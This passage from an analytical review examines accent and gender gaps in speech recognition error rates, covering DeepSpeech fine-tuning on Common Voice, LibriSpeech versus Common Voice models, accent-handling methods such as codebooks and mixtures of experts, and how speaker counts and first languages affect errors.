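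Meyer and colleagues found no evidence that gender and accent were related in their corpus and left other combinations, such as age and accent, for future work. Gender could explain little of the result anyway, because the difference between men and women was less than three points.

### Fine-tuning on Common Voice

Meyer and colleagues then tried to shrink the gap by fine-tuning, which means training the released model further. In the first round, they used all 62,718 clips in Common Voice's English training set, including those without labels. They made 100 passes through the data at a tenth of the original learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. They wanted this round to adapt the model to the speaking style and noise of Common Voice.

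In the second round, they trained separate copies of the resulting model, each on a single group, for another 20 passes through that group's clips at an even lower learning rate. There were 24,788 US clips, 4,527 Indian clips and 5,238 from England. The researchers didn't recheck any of the training clips, and none of them were in the Artie corpus. The gaps and ratios in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

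| Model | US CER | Indian CER | England CER | Indian–US gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.5.1 | 21.50% | 40.50% | 25.06% | 19.0 points | 1.88 |
| After all Common Voice | 19.96% | 34.45% | 22.05% | 14.5 points | 1.73 |
| Then US clips | 18.90% | 33.48% | 21.26% | 14.6 points | 1.77 |
| Then Indian clips | 19.44% | 32.77% | 21.65% | 13.3 points | 1.69 |
| Then England clips | 19.33% | 33.90% | 21.07% | 14.6 points | 1.75 |

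The gap fell from 19.0 to 13.3 points at best, a reduction of 30%, and the ratio fell too. About four-fifths of the reduction came from the first round, in which only 7% of the clips had an Indian label. The extra round on Indian clips narrowed the gap by another 1.2 points. Meyer and colleagues tested whether each group's error rate had changed significantly, but not whether the gap had, and a change as small as 1.2 points could be chance.

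Comparing the three versions makes the effect of the second round look even less specific to accent. Indian speakers' CER was 0.7 points lower after training on Indian clips (32.77%) than after training on US clips (33.48%). But the US round had over five times as many clips, so this comparison may understate the value of Indian speech. The Indian and England sets are closer in size. Training on Indian clips instead of clips from England lowered the error rate for Indian speakers by 1.1 points and raised it for speakers from England by 0.6. Matching the accent helped slightly in both cases, but most of the benefit came from more training on Common Voice clips of any kind.

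The larger improvement in the first round may have come from learning Indian pronunciations or from adapting to short sentences recorded at home. If adaptation to the recordings helped all groups equally, it couldn't have narrowed the gap. The Indian error rate fell by 15% of its original value, the England rate by 12% and the US rate by 7%, which fits the idea that training on more accents helped. But the same pattern would appear if the Indian recordings were noisier and so left more room for improvement. Repeating the first round without the Indian clips would have helped separate the two explanations. If the Indian error rate had still fallen to about 34%, Indian speech in the training data could not have been the main cause.

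Training data may explain more than 30% of the gap. The experiment added only 4,527 Indian clips, about six hours of speech at five seconds per clip, to a model that had already learned from thousands of hours of mostly American speech. It didn't test what would have happened if Mozilla had trained DeepSpeech on equal amounts of Indian and US English from the start.

Whether an improvement was significant depended heavily on sample size. The error rate for England fell by 4.0 points after both rounds, from 25.06% to 21.07%, but Meyer and colleagues found no significant improvement. They did find one for US speakers, whose rate fell by only 2.6 points after the US round, because there were four times as many US clips. Both models had transcribed the same clips, but the test did not compare the two transcripts of each clip. Doing so would have cancelled out differences in difficulty between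 clips and made smaller improvements easier to detect.

### A gender gap that became significant

Fine-tuning widened the gap in error rates between men and women. The original model had a CER of 27.40% for men and 30.14% for women, a difference of 2.7 points that wasn't significant (p = 0.061). After the first round of fine-tuning, the rates were 23.70% and 27.25%, and the gap of 3.6 points was significant (p = 0.042). Meyer and colleagues concluded that they had inadvertently created a bias, and attributed it to the larger number of male voices in Common Voice. The original training collections were much more balanced, with women making up 53% of Fisher, 48% of LibriSpeech and 44% of Switchboard.

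The gap between men and women was already there and grew by less than a point while both groups' error rates fell, so "created" is too strong. After a second round of training on women's clips, the gap was 2.8 points, nearly the same as at the start, but it was now statistically significant (p < 0.05). Oddly, women's CER was slightly lower after a second round on men's clips (25.80%) than after one on women's clips (25.91%). As with accents, the choice of group made little difference in the second round.

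The explanation about male voices is still reasonable, and it may help explain Mozilla's later warning about "US male accents". Mozilla added Common Voice to the training data in version 0.6, and the warning appeared in the notes for 0.9. If the mostly male recordings had the same effect there as in the fine-tuning experiment, the data Mozilla collected to broaden the range of accents would have slightly favoured men. Nobody has shown this for the released models, and the radio programmes or other training changes could also be responsible.

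### What became of DeepSpeech

Mozilla laid off about 250 employees in August 2020, three months after Meyer and colleagues presented their study. In *Future of DeepSpeech / STT after recent changes at Mozilla*, Reuben Morais told users that version 1.0 was nearly ready but that the team didn't know whether the project had a future at the company. Mozilla never released that version. In April 2021, it announced in *DeepSpeech update, grant and playbook* that its staff would stop maintaining the code and that it would offer grants to people who built applications with it.

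Mozilla kept Common Voice going. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, told VentureBeat that good open-source recognisers were emerging but still failed for many languages and accents, so Mozilla would invest in "voice data sets rather than our own speech engine" (*Mozilla winds down DeepSpeech development, announces grant program*). The chip maker Nvidia put $1.5 million into Common Voice at the same time.

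Morais and Meyer were among the founders of the company Coqui, which they announced in Coqui's *A new in (speech tech) town*. Coqui developed its own version of the recogniser but later stopped maintaining it, explaining that attention had shifted to newer models such as Whisper. Mozilla closed the original code to further changes in June 2025, and its *Project DeepSpeech* page now describes the project as discontinued. The old releases remain available, so researchers can still run version 0.5.1 on the Artie clips and check the published figures.

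## Models trained on audiobooks and models trained on Common Voice

Comparing models trained on different collections from the start shows more about what the data contributes than the DeepSpeech fine-tuning experiment, which began with a model trained mostly on American speech. *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art ASR Systems on Non-Native English* (Hollands, Blackburn and Christensen, 2022) compared recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, with recognisers trained on Common Voice. The Common Voice models made fewer errors for second-language speakers, but how much the gap narrowed depended on the recogniser's design.

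### Two designs, two training sets

One design was a transformer, a neural network that compares every part of a recording with every other part. The other, a CRDNN, combines convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, with recurrent layers, which carry information along the recording. Hollands and colleagues downloaded the two LibriSpeech models pretrained from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, and trained the two Common Voice models themselves. They also tested Amazon's and Google's commercial services, both set to US English.

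The main test set was the Speech Accent Archive, in which about 500 first-language and just over 1,500 second-language English speakers read the same passage. The second-language speakers grew up with 191 different languages. The second test set contains unscripted phone calls by second-language speakers only, so it can't be used to compare the two groups. The gaps and ratios below are calculated from the published error rates.

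| Model | Training data | First-language WER | Second-language WER | Gap | Gap ratio | Phone calls WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | LibriSpeech | 11.23% | 29.55% | 18.3 points | 2.63 | 31.60% |
| Transformer | Common Voice | 11.86% | 20.13% | 8.3 points | 1.70 | 29.46% |
| CRDNN | LibriSpeech | 5.48% | 21.57% | 16.1 points | 3.94 | 24.44% |
| CRDNN | Common Voice | 6.01% | 20.39% | 14.4 points | 3.39 | 22.68% |
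| Amazon | Not public | 10.19% | 19.72% | 9.5 points | 1.94 | 23.90% |
| Google | Not public | 11.34% | 24.62% | 13.3 points | 2.17 | 24.91% |

Training on Common Voice lowered second-language speakers' error rates and narrowed their gap with first-language speakers in both designs. Their WER fell by 9.4 points with the transformer but only 1.2 points with the CRDNN. The transformer's gap shrank by more than half. The CRDNN's gap shrank by 1.7 points, nearly a third of which came from a slightly higher error rate for first-language speakers.

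The transformer trained on Common Voice has the smallest gap in the table, but it and the CRDNN trained on the same collection both got about 20% of second-language speakers' words wrong. The transformer's gap is smaller because it made twice as many errors as the CRDNN for first-language speakers.

Each model design was trained on each collection, so the effect of design can be separated from the effect of data. But the results don't show which difference between the collections mattered. Common Voice has more varied accents and microphones and uses different sentences, and Hollands and colleagues don't report how many hours of it they used. The LibriSpeech models also came from other developers, who may have trained them differently. There is only one model for each combination and no confidence intervals, so the CRDNN's improvement of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

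Hollands and colleagues mistakenly describe Common Voice as spontaneous speech. Volunteers read its sentences from a screen, so training on unscripted speech can't be why the Common Voice models did about two points better on the phone calls.

They also tried all 16 of Google's models for different varieties of English. The Ghanaian model had an average word error rate of 19.6% for second-language speakers in the Archive, five points lower than the US model, and was best or joint best for 122 of the 191 first languages. The Indian model's error rate for speakers from India was 44%. Google doesn't disclose what data each model was trained on, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of training data, but they show that a model's label is a poor guide to which speakers it works well for. Choosing the best model for each first language would cut the average error rate to 17.8%. That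 figure is probably too optimistic, because the Archive has only about eight speakers per language and the lowest of 16 error rates will often be low by chance.

### Audiobook models on Common Voice accents

LibriSpeech is small by current standards, so its models might do badly on unfamiliar accents simply because they were trained on too little data. In *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System*, Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained on 44,500 hours of audiobooks, more than 40 times as much as LibriSpeech, on about 321,000 Common Voice clips with accent labels. The model did best on US, Canadian, Irish, English and New Zealand accents. Its WER was up to 10 points higher for others, particularly Asian accents. The paper lists the size of each accent group but shows the error rates only in a chart, without exact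 figures.

| Accent | Clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 171,000 | 3,747 | 46 |
| England | 47,000 | 1,079 | 44 |
| India | 34,000 | 1,068 | 32 |
| Philippines | 2,000 | 59 | 34 |
| Singapore | 2,000 | 33 | 61 |
| Hong Kong | 1,000 | 72 | 14 |
| Malaysia | 600 | 46 | 13 |

They concluded that the model favoured the accents most common in its training data. But they had to estimate how common each accent was, because the audiobooks have no accent labels. They used a table on the wiki of LibriVox, the volunteer project that recorded the books. It listed 48 readers from the US and Canada, 26 from the UK, and one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. According to a post in *Pronunciation help*, a thread on the LibriVox forum, readers entered their own accents in this table, apparently many years ago, and the project now has over 10,000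 readers. The table therefore covers less than 1% of them, and it counts readers instead of hours of audio.

It is plausible that many of the readers were American and few were Indian. But the figures that Cámbara and colleagues quote don't cover Ireland or New Zealand, whose speakers were among the best recognised. Those speakers may have been recognised well because their accents resemble British or American ones, or because most of them grew up with English. The study does show that training on a very large amount of audiobook speech doesn't remove the gap.

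Other studies give exact error rates for models trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training recordings and tested on Common Voice. *How Accents Confound* (Prasad and Jyothi, 2020) used DeepSpeech2, a different model from Mozilla's DeepSpeech. *Best of Both Worlds* (Das, Bodapati and colleagues, 2021) used QuartzNet, a convolutional model, and *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) used the base version of wav2vec 2.0.

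| Study | Indian test clips | US WER | Indian WER | Gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Jyothi | 1,000 | 20.4% | 49.1% | 28.7 points | 2.41 |
| Das and colleagues | 6,384 | 15.6% | 38.5% | 22.8 points | 2.46 |
| Parekh | 100 | 19.4% | 40.7% | 21.3 points | 2.10 |

All three models got more than twice as many words wrong for Indian speakers as for US speakers. Prasad and Jyothi matched their test most carefully, choosing clips so that the accent groups read largely the same sentences and leaving out recordings too poor for their alignment software to process. Character error rates in their test were 10.9% for US speakers and 31.6% for Indian speakers. That gap of 20.7 points is close to the 19.0 points that Meyer and colleagues measured for DeepSpeech on the Artie Bias Corpus, where the groups read different sentences. Sentence difficulty is therefore unlikely to have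 caused much of the DeepSpeech gap.

The results for smaller accent groups are less consistent. Das and colleagues found a WER of 51% for Scottish speakers, well above their rate for Indian speakers, while Prasad and Jyothi found 37%, well below their own rate for Indian speakers. Parekh's model got 39.4% of words wrong for Welsh speakers, nearly as many as for Indian speakers. A few prolific contributors may have determined these rates, since Das and colleagues drew test clips at random and the copy of Common Voice that Cámbara and colleagues used had only 33 Welsh speakers.

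Parekh's 21.3-point gap is between the best and worst of seven accents (African, Bermudian, Indian, Malaysian, Singaporean, US and Welsh). With only 100 clips per accent, chance alone would raise some error rates and lower others, which tends to inflate the gap between the highest and lowest. Parekh also didn't control for recording conditions.

### Training on Common Voice without Indian speech

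Meyer and colleagues didn't repeat their DeepSpeech fine-tuning without the Indian clips, but Das and colleagues ran a similar test on QuartzNet. They trained it further on about 180 hours of Common Voice speech, all labelled US English.

| Accent | WER before | WER after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.64% | 8.98% | 43% |
| England | 17.81% | 13.88% | 22% |
| India | 38.46% | 25.96% | 33% |
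| Australia | 26.09% | 21.20% | 19% |
| Scotland | 51.15% | 42.14% | 18% |

Without any transcribed Indian speech, the Indian WER fell by 12.5 points and the gap with US speakers fell from 22.8 to 17.0 points, a reduction of 26%. DeepSpeech's gap fell by a similar 24% in its first round of fine-tuning, which did include Indian clips. The two studies used different models and error measures, but the similarity suggests that much of DeepSpeech's improvement came from adapting to the recordings and sentences in Common Voice.

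Accent still affected error rates after the extra training. US speakers had the largest relative reduction in errors, and the gap between England and the US grew from 2.2 to 4.9 points. The ratio of Indian to US errors also rose, from 2.46 to 2.89. These figures may overstate the benefit of the extra training, because Das and colleagues assigned clips to the training and test sets at random. Common Voice contained many repeated sentences at the time, so the model could have learned a test sentence from a training clip of an American reading it.

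Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues divided the collection more carefully in *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (2023). No speaker appears in both the training and test sets, and most of the test sentences don't appear in training. The training clips cover US, English, Australian, Canadian and Scottish accents. The test set adds nine others, including Indian, so researchers can measure how well a recogniser handles accents it wasn't trained on. Prabhu and colleagues published the division, and later studies have used it.

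*Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) started from HuBERT, a model that first learns from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the audio. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) first trained a FastConformer model on LibriSpeech. The table shows both papers' baseline models, without any special treatment of accents.

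| Model | Training | US WER | Indian WER | Gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer (2023) | 100 hours of Common Voice | 13.3% | 29.4% | 16.1 points | 2.21 |
| Conformer (2023) | 620 hours of Common Voice | 5.6% | 14.9% | 9.3 points | 2.64 |
| HuBERT (2024) | LibriSpeech and 620 hours of Common Voice without transcripts, then 100 hours with them | 5.9% | 12.2% | 6.3 points | 2.07 |
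| FastConformer, large (2026) | LibriSpeech, then 100 hours of Common Voice | 7.7% | 18.5% | 10.8 points | 2.40 |

None of the Common Voice training clips had an Indian label, yet the Conformer's Indian WER halved when the training data grew from 100 to 620 hours. Training on untranscribed recordings helped even more. The gap in points therefore depends heavily on the recogniser's overall accuracy. But the ratio hardly improved, and all four models made more than twice as many errors for Indian speakers. The Indian test set has only 492 clips, so differences of a point or so between models may not be reliable.

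These experiments also better test whether errors follow an accent's share of the training data. The 100-hour set had 64 hours of US speakers and 2.7 hours of Scottish speakers, but the Conformer's WER was 13.3% for US speakers and 13.4% for Scottish speakers. The Scottish test set lasts only about ten minutes, so the near tie could be luck. Share also can't explain the differences among accents left out of training, where WER was 17.9% for Welsh, 19.9% for New Zealand, 32.2% for Malaysian and 34.7% for Singaporean. Welsh and New Zealand English are closer to accents in the training set, and more of their speakers are likely to have grown up with English.

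Prabhu and colleagues also trained the Conformer on 100 hours divided evenly among the five accents, which are mostly similar. The even split didn't help speakers of the nine other accents, for whom the average WER was 23.9%, compared with 23.7% for the uneven mix.

### Removing accent information or adding it

Another way to narrow the gap is to change how the recogniser handles accents. Domain adversarial training aims to make the recogniser discard the accent and keep the words, which would be possible if an accent were only a distortion of the words. A second network predicts the accent from the recogniser's internal representation of the audio, and training adjusts the recogniser so that these predictions fail.

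Adversarial training has brought little benefit. Das and colleagues report a 33% improvement across accents for their version, but nearly all of that came from further training on US clips. That step alone cut the average WER from 19.92% to 13.42%, and their adversarial method lowered it only to 13.28%. In the 2023 experiments by Prabhu and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the average WER for the nine new accents from 23.7% to 23.4%, and the WER for Indian accents didn't improve.

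Parekh tried to remove accent information directly from wav2vec 2.0. After the model's third layer, each slice of audio is a list of 768 numbers. Parekh averaged these over each clip and found eight directions in the 768-dimensional space that best distinguished the accents. A classifier restricted to those directions identified the accent 96% of the time. The intervention then removed half of the representation's component along them:

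e′ = e − 0.5 × UUᵀe

Here e is the original representation, and UUᵀe is the part of it that lies along the eight accent directions. The rest of the model stayed the same.

The average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, but fell by 0.1 for US speakers. Parekh concludes that the features that distinguish accents overlap with those needed to recognise speech sounds, so removing accent features damages the features needed for recognition.

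The changes are too small to prove that removing half of this information does harm, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help. In a related test on deliberately distorted audio, the gap shrank by 0.5 points, which Parekh dismissed as noise. Parekh didn't check whether removing eight random directions would have had the same effect, and didn't retrain the later layers to work with the altered representation.

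There is good reason to expect that result, because removing information about accent can also remove evidence about the words. When an American says something that sounds like "chair", the word is usually "chair", but a Spanish speaker may be saying "share". A recogniser can account for this only if it retains information about the accent. Otherwise, it has to interpret the sound in the same way for everyone.

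Prabhu and colleagues did the opposite and added accent information. In their 2023 system, each of the five training accents has its own codebook of 50 vectors. At every layer, the network compares each slice of audio with the vectors in the speaker's codebook and adds a weighted average of those vectors to its representation of the slice. During training, the accent label determines which codebook to use. At test time, the system has no label, so it builds candidate transcripts with all five codebooks and keeps the most probable ones.

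Using the wrong accent's codebook raised the WER. Australian speakers had a WER of 11.5% with their own codebook and 20.2% with the US one. Scottish speakers had a WER of 10.2% with their own and 18.1% with the Australian one. Yet codebooks filled with random numbers that never changed during training worked almost as well as learned ones, so codebooks may serve mainly as labels that let the rest of the network adjust to the accent.

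Codebooks lowered the average WER modestly, from 14.0% to 13.6% for the training accents and from 23.7% to 22.9% for the new ones. The improvement of up to 37% that Prabhu and colleagues highlight is for the tiny Scottish test set and is relative to adversarial training, which had made the Scottish WER worse.

Lee and colleagues used a mixture of experts instead. Their model has several small subnetworks, called experts, at three points, each initially assigned to one training accent, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. In a second stage of training, they removed the accent labels, leaving the router free to use any expert, which lowered the average WER for new accents from 14.2% to 12.5%. The router often sent Canadian speech to the US expert and Scottish speech to the England expert.

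| Baseline model | Accent method | Indian WER | Gap with US speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, 100 hours | Codebooks | 29.4% → 29.1% | 16.1 → 16.0 points |
| Conformer, 620 hours | Codebooks | 14.9% → 14.1% | 9.3 → 8.2 points |
| HuBERT | Codebooks | 12.2% → 11.6% | 6.3 → 5.7 points |
| FastConformer, large | Mixture of experts | 18.5% → 16.8% | 10.8 → 10.9 points |

The mixture of experts lowered errors for all 14 accents, but US speakers benefited slightly more than Indian speakers, so the gap between them didn't narrow. Errors fell far more for Hong Kong and Malaysian speakers, by 7.6 and 8.5 points. None of the methods reduced the Indian–US gap by much more than a point, whereas increasing the Conformer's training data from 100 to 620 hours reduced it by nearly seven.

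Two studies of second-language speech outside Common Voice also found that ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain on new accents. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that separate experts for each accent generalised to new accents about as well as regular LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) assigns experts to categories of speech sounds, which requires no accent labels. For accents left out of training, regular LoRA lowered the average WER from 17.9% to 11.4%, and the phonetic experts lowered it to 10.0%. The WER for native Hindi speakers fell from 9.3% to 6.0%, the second-lowest of the six groups, while the WER for native Vietnamese speakers was still 18.1%.

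## What changes when the speakers, hours and accents in training change

Common Voice and LibriSpeech differ in several ways, so comparing models trained on them can't show which difference matters. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of speakers, the hours per speaker and the number of accents separately. Adding speakers lowered errors for accents missing from the training data, while adding accents made little difference. But the training sets were tiny, and other experiments show that including an accent in training improves recognition for people who speak with it.

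### More speakers or more hours

Yong and colleagues started from MMS, a Meta speech model already trained on recordings in many languages. For English, they trained it further on audiobooks read by Americans, then tested it on English spoken by one native speaker each of Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. They also trained a Spanish model on Mexican speakers from Common Voice and tested it on accents from Spain. They reported character error rate, which correlated closely with word error rate in their tests (r = 0.92).

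| Speakers | Minutes per speaker | Total | English CER | Spanish CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 5 hours | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 5 hours | 15.9% | 7.5% |
| 15 | 20 | 5 hours | 15.7% | 7.2% |

With total training speech fixed at five hours, error rates fell in both languages as the number of speakers increased. In English, most of the improvement came from going from five speakers to ten. In Mandarin, going from five speakers to 15 cut the CER for unfamiliar regional accents from 60.3% to 39.9%, using only two and a half hours of speech.

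Extra hours of training speech were more useful when they came from many speakers than from one. Yong and colleagues trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American. Error rates for other Americans kept falling as the hours increased, but the character error rate for second-language speakers stayed at around 20%. Training on one speaker gives a model no way to separate the features of a speech sound from those of that person's voice. Additional speakers help with this, but they also bring different microphones and rooms, which may account for some of the benefit.

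To test accent variety, the researchers kept the training set at 20 speakers with an hour of speech each and replaced up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian or New Zealand speakers. The character error rate (CER) fell slightly at first and then rose. This is weak evidence against accent variety, because at least 16 of the 20 speakers were still American and all the added accents were first-language accents. The experiment doesn't show whether adding Korean or Arabic speakers to the training data would have helped Hindi speakers.

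The English test also had only one speaker per first language, so it can't show which groups benefited. The Spanish test had 647 speakers, so its evidence that training on more speakers helps is more convincing.

Yong and colleagues intended their advice for languages with little recorded speech. Their largest English set with several speakers contained 20 hours of speech, while DeepSpeech 0.5.1 was trained on over 3,000 hours. Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022), in *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, found that the benefit of extra speakers levels off. They used self-training, in which a model transcribes new recordings and then learns from its own transcripts. With ten hours of transcribed LibriSpeech recordings, increasing the number of speakers from 24 to 120 lowered WER from 28.3% to 23.2%, but increasing it further to 251 lowered WER only to 23.0%.

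For wav2vec 2.0, which first learns from untranscribed audio, the amount of that audio mattered far more. Increasing it from about 106 to 443 hours, with the same 1,040 speakers, cut WER from 47.2% to 22.8%. Berrebbi and colleagues did not study accents, but their results suggest that the best mix of speakers and hours depends on the training method.

### Equal-sized training sets from French Common Voice

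In *Some voices are too common*, Maison and Estève (2023) used more data and many more speakers. They fine-tuned a version of wav2vec 2.0 on sets of 50,000 French Common Voice clips (about 71 hours per set). Some sets contained only women, only men or only one age group. Others contained only speakers who chose the label "French of France", only speakers with other accents, or half of each. The "high diversity" set was balanced by gender, age and accent. They tested every model on the same 16,104 clips.

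The table shows the results by accent, with gaps and ratios calculated from the published WERs. Speakers with other accents may include people who grew up speaking French in other countries.

| Training set | Speakers | WER, French of France | WER, other accents | Gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 4.8 points | 1.38 |
| French of France only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 points | 1.52 |
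| Other accents only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.6 points | 1.26 |
| Half and half | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% | 4.6 points | 1.34 |
| High diversity | 1,079 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 4.1 points | 1.32 |

The accents in the training data affected the WER when the number of speakers was the same. With 432 speakers in each training set, replacing speakers from France with speakers of other accents lowered the WER for other accents by 1.9 points and nearly halved the gap. Maison and Estève emphasise that training on one group did not make the model better for that group than training on a random sample did. For speakers with other accents, the WER was 17.6% after training on their accents alone and 17.4% after training on the random sample, but the random sample had twelve times as many speakers.

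This is consistent with the English experiment, which tested only accents that were missing from training. Including an accent can help its own speakers without helping speakers of other accents. The French comparison may understate the benefit, because the researchers had to repeat some clips to fill the set of other accents. But they trained only one model on each of these sets and gave no confidence intervals for the gaps.

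Gender followed the same pattern. The WER for women was 17.7% after training only on men, 16.9% after training only on women and 16.3% after training on the random sample. The age groups are harder to compare because the older set had 510 speakers and the young set had 1,303.

Increasing the number of speakers improved results for every group. Using all 6,756 speakers in the official training set, still with 50,000 clips, lowered the overall WER from 13.7% to 13.4%. Adding speakers from the development set, for a total of 9,500, lowered it to 13.3%. These gains are small, but sets with very few speakers did much worse. A set with one clip from each of the 6,756 speakers performed about as well as a set more than seven times its size that had few speakers.

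French Common Voice needs this kind of sampling because one volunteer recorded 7% of the training clips and ten recorded a quarter. English has a similar problem in some accent groups, such as Scottish speakers, who averaged 255 clips each. A developer with room for 5,000 Scottish clips would probably do better to take about 19 from each speaker than to take every clip from the most prolific ones. Counting an accent's hours but not its speakers can therefore overstate how well the training data represents it.

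The size of the French accent gap may not carry over to English. Models trained on LibriSpeech often had WERs at least 20 points higher for Indian speakers than for US speakers, while none of the French gaps exceeded seven points. Maison and Estève believe that the remaining French gap came from the pretrained model, which was trained on 7,739 hours of French with almost no accented speech, but they didn't test this by changing the pretraining data.

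Alonzo-Canul, Lecouteux and Portet (2025), in *Vers l'apprentissage de modèles auto-supervisés de reconnaissance automatique de la parole*, trained wav2vec 2.0 on different subsets of English Common Voice. They measured gaps only by gender and age because contributors' descriptions of their accents were too inconsistent.

### Equal hours for eight accents

*The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing what happens when Indian and US speakers have equal shares of the training data. Its training set had 20 hours of speech from each of eight countries. The speakers read sentences into phones in fairly quiet rooms, so recording conditions probably varied less than in Common Voice.

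The organisers trained a transformer and an older design called a chain model, which has separate acoustic and language models. They then repeated the training with 160 hours of LibriSpeech added. The table shows WERs for recordings held out from the challenge's training set.

| Accent | Chain model, equal hours | Chain model, LibriSpeech added | Transformer, equal hours | Transformer, LibriSpeech added |
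|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 15.95% | 13.05% | 9.96% | 7.70% |
| British | 16.88% | 14.21% | 10.06% | 7.76% |
| Indian | 17.48% | 18.26% | 10.05% | 8.41% |
| Chinese | 20.97% | 20.76% | 11.77% | 10.88% |
| Korean | 11.46% | 11.76% | 7.69% | 7.59% |
| Japanese | 9.78% | 10.15% | 6.79% | 6.37% |
| Portuguese | 10.27% | 9.96% | 7.45% | 6.42% |
| Russian | 6.67% | 6.95% | 5.26% | 4.68% |

With equal training hours, the gap between Indian and US speakers was 1.5 points for the chain model and 0.1 for the transformer. Adding LibriSpeech widened it to 5.2 and 0.7 points. The test recordings stayed the same, so microphones and sentence difficulty can't explain the change. In the chain model, the LibriSpeech audiobooks lowered WER by almost three points for US and British speakers but raised it slightly for Indian speakers. These results are some of the best evidence that the mix of accents in the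 training data affects the gap.

The near tie with equal hours is less certain. The chain model's WER was less than half as high for Russian speakers as for US speakers, so something other than accent must have affected the results. The US speakers may have spoken faster or read harder sentences, which would have made the gap for Indian speakers look smaller. Shi and colleagues also note that the held-out set has only a few speakers.

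Smaller additions of accented speech have helped too. In *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022), adding about 45 hours of it when fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 reduced the WER for accented speakers from 28.8% to 20.4%, without changing the WER on a test set of ordinary short queries. Since the added recordings resembled those in the accented test, the model may have improved partly by adapting to their sound quality or subject matter.

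*PAREDA* (2026) reports less consistent results from fine-tuning on one accent alone, whether Indian, Australian or Chinese. Small models then made many more errors on the other accents. A medium-sized model improved on all three, but a large one got worse on Australian speech after training on it. The recordings were technical discussions, so vocabulary and filler words also affected the results.

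### First languages and their distance from English

If someone pronounces "bit" and "beat" identically, a recogniser has to rely on context to tell them apart, even if it was trained on thousands of such speakers. Recognisers could therefore make more errors on speakers whose first languages lack many English sound contrasts, however much of their speech is in the training data. But many speakers keep small differences between such words, and a recogniser could learn to use them.

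Chan, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*, tested the commercial transcription service Otter on 24 varieties of English, 21 of them spoken as a second language. WER was lower for the varieties that Otter claimed to support. In both groups, though, WER was higher for people whose first language was a tonal one such as Mandarin, in which pitch distinguishes words.

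*Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes* (Choe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines individual speech sounds in Otter's transcripts of 1,227 people. Everyone read the same passage from the Speech Accent Archive, so differences in text can't explain the results. The researchers used a pronunciation dictionary to convert the correct and transcribed words into sounds, compared the two, and tested whether features of each first language predicted particular errors.

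One feature was whether the language allows consonant clusters, such as the "sk" in "ask". Speakers of languages without clusters, including Japanese and Vietnamese, had about 0.43 more cluster errors each than the average of the language types (p = 0.002). In a 77-word passage, that would add roughly half a percentage point to WER if every such error made a different word wrong. Speakers of languages that allow clusters only at the start or only at the end of a syllable, such as Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, did not differ significantly from speakers of languages that allow both.

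Otter also confused consonants such as "g" and "k" least for speakers whose first languages distinguish them as English does. Vowel errors tended to occur when the speaker's first language has fewer vowels than English. For Hindi speakers, they were concentrated among vowels like those in "bit" and "beat". But the researchers assigned languages to vowel-error categories after looking at the errors and did not use a statistical test. They also put Hindi and Urdu in different categories, although the two have very similar sound systems.

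These studies can show that errors follow patterns in speakers' first languages, but not that the patterns would persist with enough training data, because Otter doesn't disclose what it trained on. Its list of supported accents includes Indian and Chinese but doesn't give the hours of training speech for either. Otter may have trained on much more German-accented than Chinese-accented speech, which would produce a similar difference even if tone had no effect. The studies also don't measure how much supporting an accent reduces errors, since Otter may have chosen to support accents it already recognised well.

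The two explanations also overlap, because a person's first language influences which pronunciations they use, and the training data determines which of those the recogniser has learned. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* found that pronunciations that were rare or absent in a recogniser's training data led to consistent errors across speakers.

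Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for the tone effect in models with published weights. Nvidia's Canary-1B had a WER of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages and 5.5% for speakers of stress-accent languages. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second, although Roll and Graham call it more than double. The groups were uneven, with 21 tonal and 79 stress-accent entries. Roll and Graham combined collections of very different difficulty and describe no adjustment for speakers' English proficiency. The comparison also doesn't control for how much of each accent Canary trained on.

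Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested distance from English more generally. They scored each first language from 0 (identical to English) to 100 (unrelated) and compared the scores with errors from four open models on six collections. Greater distance generally went with more errors, but it explained anywhere from 1% to 56% of the variation. To combine the collections, they used a model of the form

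log(expected WER) = baseline + β × distance + collection effect

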